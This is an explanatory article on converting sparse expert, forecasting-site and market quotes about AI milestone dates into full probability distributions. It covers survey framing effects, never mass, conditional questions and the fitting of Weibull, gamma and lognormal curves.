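# Turning sparse expert and market quotes into probability distributions over AI dates

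## What is quoted about AI dates, and what does a full forecast contain?

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone, often called AI timelines, come from surveys of researchers, panels of experts, online forecasting sites and betting markets. A complete forecast is a probability distribution over dates, which gives the probability that the milestone will arrive by any given date. Most sources publish much less, such as the year by which a forecaster thinks the chance reaches 50%, or the market price of a contract with a deadline. Readers interested in a different year have to estimate its probability themselves. Each pair of a date and a probability is a *quote*. The methods for turning a few quotes into a distribution come from survey research, finance and Bayesian statistics, and all of them add assumptions that are not in the quotes.

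Four kinds of source supply most of the numbers. Katja Grace's research project surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals, most recently for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the dates these researchers named. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. About 1,900 people have answered the question used here from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The market prices come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of a crypto wallet trade with real money. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual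 work, though the definitions in the table vary.

| Source and date of the quotes | Milestone | Quotes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey | Every occupation becomes automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
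| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | Public announcement of a first "general AI system" that passes set tests of knowledge, coding and robotics | 25% by 26 March 2028, 50% by 8 November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Real-money market, 3 April 2026 (Solflare) | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |

No row holds more than four numbers, and the milestones differ as much as the dates do. The market contract depends on an announcement by one company, so a rival could build AGI in 2028 without the contract paying out. The panel's milestone requires a majority of panelists to agree, which could take a while after the system exists. The Metaculus question includes robotics, so a system that did all office work perfectly might not qualify.

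The two survey rows are the hardest to reconcile. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably take over every occupation too, yet the researchers put the second milestone 56 years after the first. Portfolio reports that the researchers have no clear explanation, though the definitions and wording probably account for part of the gap. *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions in the previous round, so few people had to face the conflict in their own answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, put that round's gap at 69 years and add that wording alone can move the date for a single definition by ten to fifteen years. They also find that much disagreement remains even when definitions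 and information are the same. The table's rows are therefore not points on one curve, and any reconstruction has to start from quotes about one milestone.

### The quantities in a full forecast

The *event-date distribution*, F_t(d), is the probability, judged on day t, that the milestone arrives by date d. F_t(d) never falls as d moves later, because a milestone that arrives by 2032 has also arrived by 2037. The probability that the milestone arrives between dates a and b is F_t(b) − F_t(a), which statisticians call the *mass* on that interval.

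The *survival probability* is the chance that the milestone has still not arrived by date d:

S_t(d) = 1 − F_t(d)

The *hazard* is the probability that the milestone arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. For a period that runs from a to b, it is the mass on the period divided by the survival probability at its start:

h(a, b) = [F_t(b) − F_t(a)] / S_t(a)

F_t can also be calculated from the hazards. The survival probability after three periods, meaning the chance that the milestone has not arrived in any of them, is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃), and one minus that product is F₃. A forecaster who finds it easier to estimate the chance of arrival next year, assuming the milestone has not arrived by then, can therefore build the whole distribution from hazards without losing information.

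A *quantile* is the earliest date by which F_t reaches a given probability. The median is the 50% quantile, the quartiles are the 25% and 75% quantiles, and the 90th percentile is the 90% quantile. A fixed-year question asks for the probability at a given year, which is a value of F_t, and a fixed-probability question asks for the year at a given probability, which is a quantile, so either answer gives one point on the curve.

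The curve need not reach 100%. The *never mass* is the probability that the milestone never arrives, or does not arrive within the period considered. It equals the survival probability at the end of that period. If the never mass is 20%, F_t rises only to 80%, and the forecast has no 90th percentile because there is no date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 90% likely.

People can easily drop the never mass when they repeat a forecast. The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional probabilities by 80% gives an F_t of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100, which puts the unconditional median somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because every figure is a median over panelists, and the median panelist may differ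 from one question to the next. Reading the panel's forecast as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 still overstates the probability by about ten percentage points.

### An invented set of quotes

One set of invented numbers will serve to compare the methods. On 1 January 2027, the probability that some AI milestone arrives is

- 20% within 2 years (by 1 January 2029),
- 45% within 5 years (by 1 January 2032),
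- 65% within 10 years (by 1 January 2037).

All three concern the same milestone, under the same definition, on the same day. Most real data are less consistent. Subtraction gives the masses, and the formulas above give the other columns.

| Period after 1 January 2027 | Mass | F_t at the end | Survival at the end | Hazard over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
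| Years 2 to 5 | 25% | 45% | 55% | 31% |
| Years 5 to 10 | 20% | 65% | 35% | 36% |
| Later or never | 35% | – | – | – |

The hazards seem to climb partly because the periods get longer. The constant yearly hazard that would produce the same drop in survival is 10.6% in the first period, 11.7% in the second and 8.6% in the third. By this measure, if the milestone has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is highest in the second period.

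The quotes fix only those four masses. They do not determine how the 25% between years 2 and 5 is distributed. All of it could fall in one month of 2029, or it could be spread evenly across the three years. The median must lie between years 5 and 10, because F_t rises from 45% to 65% over that period, but the quotes do not determine the year.

The quotes constrain the mean even less. If every arrival came at the start of its period, the mean wait would be 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.35 × 10 = 5 years, which is the lowest mean the quotes allow. The mean grows without limit as the last 35% moves further into the future, and it is infinite if any of that 35% is assigned to "never".

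Two forecasters can agree on all three quotes and still disagree about what happens after 2037. Suppose both spread the first three probability masses evenly within their periods. The first forecaster spreads the remaining 35% evenly over years 10 to 20, which gives a mean wait of 7.8 years and a 90th percentile a little past year 17. The second puts all 35% on never, so the forecast has no finite mean and no 90th percentile. The two forecasts are identical for someone planning around the next decade, but the quotes don't show how long a slow case might take. Any estimate of that from a fitted curve comes from the choice of curve.

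### Two dates in every forecast

F_t(d) contains two dates. The *quotation date* t is the day somebody makes the forecast, and the *event date* d is the day the milestone might arrive. Newspaper summaries tend to report only the event date.

An event date quoted alone can hide a change in the expected wait, as the history of the Metaculus question in the table shows. In February 2025 the community's median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was 4 April 2030. A copy of the page that the Longterm Wiki stored on 15 March 2026 gives September 2032, and by 26 October 2026 the median was back to 8 November 2030. The first and last dates are only about seven months apart, but the wait rose from about five years to six and a half, then fell to about four. In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% year for machines that do every task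 moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. By Portfolio's count, the wait fell from 45 years to 18.

Phrases such as "within five years" mix the two dates. If a forecaster gives a 45% chance of arrival within five years on 1 January 2027 and repeats the sentence a year later, the deadline moves from 1 January 2032 to 1 January 2033. The forecaster has then lowered the probability of arrival by the old deadline, unless they put no probability on the year between the two. Comparing quotes from different days therefore requires converting every waiting time into a calendar date first.

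The quotation date also limits which event dates make sense. If the milestone has not arrived by day t, and the forecaster knows it, then F_t(d) should be zero for every d up to t. The companion question on Metaculus, about a "weakly general" AI system, breaks this rule. On 26 October 2026 its median was 3 September 2027 and its lower quartile was 23 September 2026. The community therefore had a quarter of its probability on dates more than a month in the past, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may not have revised old forecasts, or may believe that a system has already met the criteria and the question has yet to be resolved. If the cause is old forecasts, the published median is too early, because removing the expired quarter and rescaling the rest would move it later.

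### Whose distribution?

Numbers that look alike can also describe different things. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These are three points on his event-date distribution, so the distance between 2027 and 2045 measures one person's uncertainty.

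An *opinion distribution* measures how far people differ from each other. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that it exists already, 24.3% that it could come within two years, 19.4% that it would take three to five years, and 3.9% that it is impossible. The first three shares add up to 66%, but this is not the probability of AGI within five years, because each researcher picked one answer without saying how sure they were of it. Those who picked "three to five years" may have thought a wait of twenty years nearly as likely.

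The spread of opinion among forecasters can be completely different from the uncertainty each of them has. A hundred forecasters who share the same wide distribution all have the same median, so their opinions have no spread even though each forecaster is very uncertain. If each were instead certain of a different year, there would be a wide spread of opinion and no individual uncertainty.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey that shows both individual uncertainty and disagreement between respondents. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers from the 170 respondents were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The gap of about 50 years between the first and last gives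 a rough idea of how unsure a typical respondent was. The answers to the 50% question had a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years, which describe disagreement between respondents. The mean is an average of many people's medians, made later by a few who chose years far in the future (the form allowed years up to 5000), and is not the mean of any respondent's distribution over the event date.

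Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of giving a year, and 1.2% did so for the 10% question, 4.1% for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question. A respondent who ticks "never" at 90% gives "never" a probability above 10%. The 16.5% is the share of respondents who did this, so it would be a mistake to use it as the probability of "never" in a forecast. The averages leave these respondents out and therefore lean early. The same paper reprints a 2006 conference poll in which 41% of 123 participants thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. This is also a share of people, and the other participants could all have been certain that machines would eventually do so.

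Analysts often build an aggregate from individual curves, which adds to the confusion because the result looks like one person's forecast. *2022 AI expert survey results*, for example, reconstructs a curve for each respondent from a few answers and combines these curves into the group figure. The individual curves differ so much that almost any pairing of a year with a probability matches some respondent's curve. The Metaculus quartiles also come from a combined curve, which had 1.7% of its probability mass beyond the end of 2199 in the February 2025 copy.

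Market prices imply a third kind of distribution. A contract that pays one dollar if the event happens by the deadline, and costs 44 cents, is displayed as 44%. The Solflare prices form a *deadline ladder*, a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. Subtraction works on them as it does on the invented quotes, giving 15% before 2027, 11% during 2027, 18% over 2028 and 2029, and 56% later or never. This only makes sense if the prices are consistent with each other, and in particular if a later deadline never costs less than an earlier one. Even then, the result may not match any trader's beliefs. A price balances buyers against sellers, and it reflects how much they value money in each outcome as well as how likely they think it is. A probability read directly from a price is called a *risk-neutral probability*. The 56% also includes outcomes other than slow progress, such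 as another company getting there first or OpenAI succeeding without announcing it.

The invented quotes could be any of these. If they are prices, they are for three contracts at 20, 45 and 65 cents, and the tail stays missing until somebody lists a contract with a later deadline. If they are one forecaster's answers, an easier remedy is to ask that forecaster another question.

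## How should forecasters be asked?

The invented forecaster's last quote was 65% by 2037. To learn about the other 35%, a researcher could ask for the probability by 2057, or for the year by which the probability reaches 90%. The forecaster can always answer the first question, but the second has no answer if they give the event more than a 10% chance of never happening. The choice of question can also change the forecast. In one large survey of AI researchers, it moved the median by about two decades.

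### Four formats

| Format | What the invented forecaster could answer | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 20% by 2029, 45% by 2032, 65% by 2037 | One point on F_t per question, at dates the researcher chose |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% at some date before 2029, 50% between 2032 and 2037, 90% after 2037 or at no date | One point per question, at probabilities the researcher chose |
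| Bins | 20% on years 0 to 2, 25% on years 2 to 5, 20% on years 5 to 10, 35% on later or never | One point fewer than there are bins |
| Curve on screen | A curve through the three quotes that also continues past 2037 | A value of F_t at every date, from a handful of settings |

Fixed-year questions suit a reader who plans around a particular year, but the chosen years can miss most of the distribution. The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey asked for the probability that machines could do every occupation within 10, 20 and 50 years. Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. All three points lie in the bottom tenth of the distribution, so they give almost no information about when the typical respondent expected the milestone.

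Fixed-probability questions avoid this, because answers at 10%, 50% and 90% cover most of the curve wherever it lies. Their drawback is that the answers have no upper limit. Respondents were asked when machines would be 90% likely to outperform people at every task. The median answer was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years because a few people typed enormous numbers.

With bins, the forecaster divides 100% among periods that cover the whole range. The running totals give F_t and can never fall from one year to a later one, as answers to separate fixed-year questions sometimes do. The Forecasting Research Institute uses bins for a question about the size of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts put an average of 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, for a total of 70% on level 8 or higher.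 The choice of bins affects the answers, because people start from an equal share for every bin and adjust too little, as Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. A researcher who splits the next decade into five bins and leaves everything later in one will probably get earlier forecasts than one who does the reverse.

On Metaculus, forecasters move sliders to set the position and width of a hump-shaped curve over dates, and can add further humps. They see the result at once and can correct it if, for example, the curve puts an implausible 15% on next year. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could not check their answers this way, because they typed numbers into text fields and, as Adamczewski notes, never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers. But a curve on screen can look more informative than it is, because it has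 a value for every date when the forecaster may have made only two or three judgments and the rest comes from the site's choice of curve.

### Order, number and overconfidence

People usually give ranges that are too narrow for uncertain quantities. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked for ranges that should have contained the truth a stated percentage of the time, and the truth fell outside far too often. Some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Respondents did better when they gave the low end and the high end as separate answers, and better still when they also gave a middle estimate. Each extra question presumably makes people think about a different part of the range.

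The order of the questions matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust too little. A forecaster who begins with a median of 2034 may then choose a 10% year and a 90% year close to it. Many elicitation procedures therefore ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. One is the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method in which experts answer alone, see and discuss the others' answers, and then revise their own in private. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) follow it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each expert gives three numbers for each quantity, a most likely value and the two ends of a confidence interval.

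Surveys of AI dates also usually ask each expert for three points on a distribution. Two points can show where the distribution lies and how wide it is, and a third can show whether it leans to one side. A single best guess would leave out the expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the white paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts to this uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. But long questionnaires tire respondents, who then give worse answers.

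Overconfidence differs between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman had one group give the 10% or 90% value for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each was above the true value. Consistent answers would have been odds of 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since outcomes they had put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The second group erred slightly in the other direction, with odds too close to even. If the same holds for AI dates, fixed-year questions should produce flatter curves than fixed-probability questions, with more probability on both very early and very late arrival.

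### The framing effect in surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey is the largest published comparison of the two question formats for AI dates. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years. The median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance within 20 years that machines would outperform people at every task. In the second group, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

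The gap also appears at the other dates. The median answers for 10%, 50% and 90% were 5, 20 and 50 years. Straight lines between those points give a rough probability for each year the other half saw.

| Years after the 2023 survey | Median answer when asked for a probability | Estimate from the answers of those asked for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

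The half of forecasters asked for a year gave a median 50% chance of full automation of labour within 70 years, while the half asked for a probability gave a median 10% chance within 50 years. Comparing these answers directly overstates the disagreement because they refer to different dates. The first group also gave a 10% chance within 40 years, and linear interpolation between its two answers gives about 23% at 50 years, still more than double the second group's 10%.

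The pattern also holds for narrower milestones, such as the automation of retail sales work. Half of the people asked about 2043 put the probability at 50% or less, but 85% of those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50% answered 2043 or earlier. According to Adamczewski, fixed-year questions produced later forecasts throughout the survey.

Tversky and Kahneman's result explains only part of this. Staying too close to even odds would lower the answer for year 40, but it would also raise the answer for year 10 and leave the 50% point unchanged. In the survey, both answers were lower and the 50% point moved by 20 years, so something else pushed the probabilities down at every date. Perhaps a question that names a year makes people consider whether anything so drastic could happen by then, while a question that asks for a year leads them to take the event more or less for granted,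 though the survey doesn't test that explanation.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 round, gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every task by 2047. That headline date pools the answers from two halves of the respondents, which obscures their disagreement. The median answers alone would have put the date at 2043 for one half and 2063 for the other.

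The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger, at 50 years among the people asked for a year. In both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Katja Grace meant "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation, so the two questions were supposed to be closely related.

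A later survey found a weaker framing effect on a different subject. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used both formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would be able to experience the world from its own point of view, including feelings such as pleasure and pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Researchers asked for years gave medians of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. Those asked for probabilities gave medians of 1% by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

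This time the difference looks more like the one Tversky and Kahneman would predict. A straight line between the median years gives 18% by 2034. People asked for probabilities gave a higher figure at that early date (25%) and a lower one at the late date (70% against 90%). After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in the median date. But the medians can agree while the ends of the curves differ, so this result is weak reassurance for anyone who needs the rest of the curve.

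Answers at the late end can also go wrong when a form has no option for "never". Dreksler and colleagues warn that because respondents had to name a year, their forecasts may be too early. In a separate question in the same survey, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. So for at least half of the public, the probability never reaches 90%, yet the median answer to the question asking for the 90% year was 2075.

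The December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, again has a wide gap between tasks and occupations (56 years), but Portfolio gives no separate dates for the two formats. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at these venues, and a better questionnaire would not fix that.

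### Splitting "whether" from "when"

One remedy for the missing "never" is a *conditional question*, which asks for a forecast on the assumption that something else happens. In a question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists first gave the probability that a majority of them will agree before 2100 that it exists, and then the year in which they expect this, assuming it happens. The first answer separates out the probability of "never". In the second, every panelist can name a year by which they are 90% confident, because the probability reaches 100% under the assumption.

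For one person the two answers combine exactly:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100)

Suppose, for this illustration only, that the invented forecaster gives 80% before 2100. Conditional on arrival before 2100, the 45% by 2032 becomes 45/80, or 56%, and the 65% by 2037 becomes 81%. Multiplying these by 80% recovers the original quotes.

The panel's rough figure of 40% by 2050 comes from multiplying two medians, 80% for the first question and 50% by 2050 for the second. Converting the median year into a median probability is harmless because, as Adamczewski points out, the median across a group's curves is the same whether taken over years or over probabilities. Multiplying the medians is less safe. For example, two imaginary panels of three people could give the same answers to each question but in different combinations.

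| Panelist | Before 2100 (both panels) | Panel 1: by 2050, given before 2100 | Panel 1: product | Panel 2: by 2050, given before 2100 | Panel 2: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% | 50% | 48% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% | 50% | 48% |

Both panels would publish an 80% chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050, so a reader would calculate a 40% chance by 2050 for both. But the median panelist gives 24% in one panel and 48% in the other. The reader's calculation works when panelists rank in the same order on both questions. An organisation that holds the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

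### The dispute over the panel's questions

The AGI question asks what the panel will agree on, so the institute can check the answers later. An earlier question of this kind led to a public argument. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The institute's white paper originally reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance of rapid progress.

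Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, calculated how much the two can differ. In titotal's example, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects about 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%, which is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule because the rule penalises the squared error. If it penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. The same 23% belief can therefore lead to either answer,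 and some panelists probably just gave their own probability instead. At least one said afterwards that he had misread the question.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow progress" scenario had AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. With no slower scenario to choose, panelists may have treated this one as the minimum and shifted their answers upward. To show how much presentation can matter, Bouchard cited the institute's own 2023 work on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

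The institute changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so only a question about the panelists' vote could be scored. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that a panelist who will always call progress rapid can still give useful information about what the other experts will say. He also said that the error has little effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence.

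On the choice of scenarios, another author replied that "best match" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author saw the extinction result as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, separate from question wording, and said the panel was running its own framing tests.

The correction settles how to report the 23%, but we still can't tell what each panelist meant by it. The institute's reply on anchoring is weaker. As Bouchard pointed out, asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording affected the answers. The framing effect in the AI Impacts survey could be detected only because the survey used two versions.

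The AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, since it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answer still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. A panelist who is 70% sure that AGI will exist before 2100 could answer 60% because the definition is strict and colleagues are hard to convince. titotal suggests separating the two by asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, the probability that each becomes the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if a scenario comes true. The institute could score the last two answers, and the first would give the forecast that most readers want.

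## How do a few points become a curve?

Even a well-asked question yields only a few points, but analysts often need the whole curve, for example to compare surveys that ask about different years. Each round of the AI Impacts survey asks about a fixed number of years from its own date, so the calendar years differ between rounds. Adamczewski points out that analysts also need full curves to pool answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities.

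An analyst can either adjust a standard formula to fit the quotes closely, or join the quotes directly and use a rule to fill the gaps. The two approaches give similar answers near the quotes but can give very different ones beyond the last quote.

### Four standard families

Here x is the number of years since the quotation date, so x = 5 means 1 January 2032 in the invented example. On a smooth curve, the hazard becomes a rate, h(x), equal to the slope of F at x divided by the survival probability S(x). Choosing a family of curves means making an assumption about how this rate changes as the wait gets longer.

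| Family | Formula | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | S(x) = e^(−λx) | Constant at λ |
| Weibull | S(x) = e^(−(x/s)^k) | (k/s)(x/s)^(k−1), which rises if k > 1, falls if k < 1 and is constant if k = 1 |
| Gamma | Density x^(a−1) e^(−x/θ) / [Γ(a) θ^a] | Rises if a > 1, falls if a < 1, and levels off at 1/θ |
| Lognormal | F(x) = Φ((ln x − μ)/σ) | Rises from zero to a peak, then falls back towards zero |

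Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The other letters are parameters that the analyst adjusts.

The exponential suits a milestone that depends on one lucky discovery. After ten years without it, the chance of success in the coming year is the same as it was at the start. A gamma curve with a = 3 describes the wait for three such discoveries in a row. Its hazard starts at zero, because all three cannot come at once, and approaches 1/θ as it becomes likely that only the last is missing. The lognormal fits a wait that is the product of many independent factors, so that taking more than twice the median time is as likely as taking less than half of it. Its hazard eventually falls, which makes sense if decades of failure suggest that the problem is harder than people thought. The Weibull's hazard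 can rise or fall over time, but it cannot do both.

None of these stories is clearly right for AI. Earlier analyses of the AI Impacts survey fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers. Adamczewski found no justification in those analyses for choosing the gamma, and he knows of no strong argument for any other family of curves.

### Two parameters and three quotes

Two quotes are enough to find two parameters. *How to determine distribution parameters from quantiles* comes with a spreadsheet that does this for six families, including the lognormal. A third quote adds an equation that the same two parameters will satisfy only by luck. For the Weibull, taking logarithms twice makes the problem visible, because the formula becomes a straight line in ln x:

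ln(−ln S(x)) = k ln x − k ln s

In the invented example, the slope k is 1.08 between the first two quotes and 0.81 between the last two. To match both, the hazard would have to rise slightly and then fall, which no Weibull can do. A lognormal also gives a straight line when Φ⁻¹(F) is plotted against ln x. The two slopes on that plot are 0.78 and 0.74, so the lognormal fits more closely.

One way out is to fit the first and last quotes exactly and see how far the curve misses the middle one. The survival probabilities are 80% at year 2 and 35% at year 10, so for the Weibull

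k = ln(ln 0.35 / ln 0.80) / ln(10/2) = 0.96

and s comes to 9.5 years. The curve then gives F(5) = 1 − e^(−(5/9.5)^0.96), or 42%, where the forecaster said 45%. The same procedure for the lognormal gives μ = 1.80 and σ = 1.31, and a probability of 44% at year 5.

An exponential has only one parameter, but it works surprisingly well here. Fitted to the first quote alone, it gives 43% by year 5 and 67% by year 10. The invented forecaster's hazard barely changes over the decade, so a constant hazard is a fair approximation.

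A curve can also pass through all three quotes if the hazard is constant within each period but changes at the quotes. Between a quote at year a and a quote at year b,

S(x) = S(a) × [S(b)/S(a)]^((x−a)/(b−a))

This method uses the yearly hazards from the first section: 10.6% until year 2, 11.7% from then until year 5, and 8.6% from then until year 10. The quotes do not determine the hazard after year 10, so the usual choice is to extend the last one. The method's weakness is that the hazard changes suddenly at each quoted date. A forecaster who happened to be asked about 2032 presumably does not believe that the hazard drops from 11.7% to 8.6% at the start of that year.

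| Curve | By year 5 | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of no arrival by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull through years 2 and 10 | 42% | 6.5 years | 23 years | 0.7% |
| Gamma through years 2 and 10 | 42% | 6.5 years | 22 years | 0.6% |
| Lognormal through years 2 and 10 | 44% | 6.0 years | 32 years | 5% |
| Constant hazard between quotes, last one extended | 45% | 6.05 years | 24 years | 0.9% |
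| Weibull with a 27% never mass | 45% | 5.8 years | None | 27% |
| Lognormal with an 8% never mass | 45% | 5.9 years | About 60 years | 11% |

The six medians lie within about eight months of each other because the quotes at years 5 and 10 largely determine the middle of the distribution. The tail depends on the assumed family, so the 90th percentile, where it exists, ranges from 22 years to about 60. The mean wait also varies, from 9.7 years for the first Weibull in the table to 14.3 for the first lognormal.

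The gap arises because the families imply different hazard rates after the last quote. At year 10 the rates are similar, at 0.10 per year for the Weibull and 0.08 for the lognormal. By year 30 the Weibull's rate has barely changed, while the lognormal's has fallen to 0.04.

The last two rows add a never mass π to an ordinary family G:

F(x) = (1 − π) G(x)

Adding a never mass supplies a third parameter, and both curves now pass through all three quotes. The Weibull needs a never mass of 27% to do so and the lognormal needs 8%. The quotes alone therefore don't determine the chance of "never", and an analyst who had tried only the Weibull would be wrong to report that the forecaster's numbers imply 27%. The choice of family can also determine whether a "90% year" exists, since the Weibull here levels off at 73% and the lognormal at 92%. The never mass has to come from the forecaster, for example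 through the conditional questions described in the previous section.

The tail is also sensitive to rounding. People tend to answer in multiples of five or ten, so the 65% by year 10 might easily have been 60% or 70%. With a constant hazard between quotes, an answer of 60% moves the 90th percentile from 24 years to 32, and an answer of 70% moves it to 19. The median stays between 5.8 and 6.5 years.

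### What counts as a close fit?

Instead of dropping the middle quote, an analyst can let the curve miss all three by a little. A *loss function* then defines how bad each miss is, and the fitting program looks for the parameters with the smallest total. Write p for a stated probability and q for the curve's probability at the same date. Two common choices are

squared error: Σ (p − q)²

log loss: −Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

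Log loss is the average penalty that the curve would receive under the log score if the stated probabilities were correct.

Squared error penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally everywhere, but moving from 50% to 55% is a small change in belief, while moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of a longer wait from 6% to 1%. Squared error also adds little penalty when the curve misses an outer answer in the direction of 0% or 100%. A curve that overshoots a stated 90% can miss by at most ten points, which adds no more than 0.01, so the program can miss that answer to match the other two. A miss at the 50% answer can add up to 0.25.

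In the published analyses of the AI Impacts survey, one respondent in the 2023 round gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. The fit reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Squared error is about the same for this miss as for a curve that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. Log loss, measured from its minimum for each answer, is more than 25 times as large for the first miss as for the second.

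Adamczewski found that using squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. When a gamma curve was far from an answer, it was always the 10% or the 90% one. Refitting with log loss removed the extreme cases and changed most of the other curves only slightly.

The code for the reanalysis, *espai* by tadamcz, can also fit a curve by minimizing squared error in years. This suits respondents who gave their answers in years, but the most distant dates, which they were probably least sure of, dominate the fit. A curve that misses a 150-year answer by 10% is off by 15 years, a squared error of 225, while the same proportional miss on a 5-year answer gives a squared error of 0.25.

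### Curves through every answer

Adamczewski prefers curves that pass through all three answers, which makes the loss function unnecessary. He argues that an analyst should override experts' answers only with a strong theoretical reason for using a particular family of distributions. Adding a third parameter to a standard family doesn't guarantee an exact fit, since he found by trial that the generalised gamma, which has three, cannot match every set of three answers.

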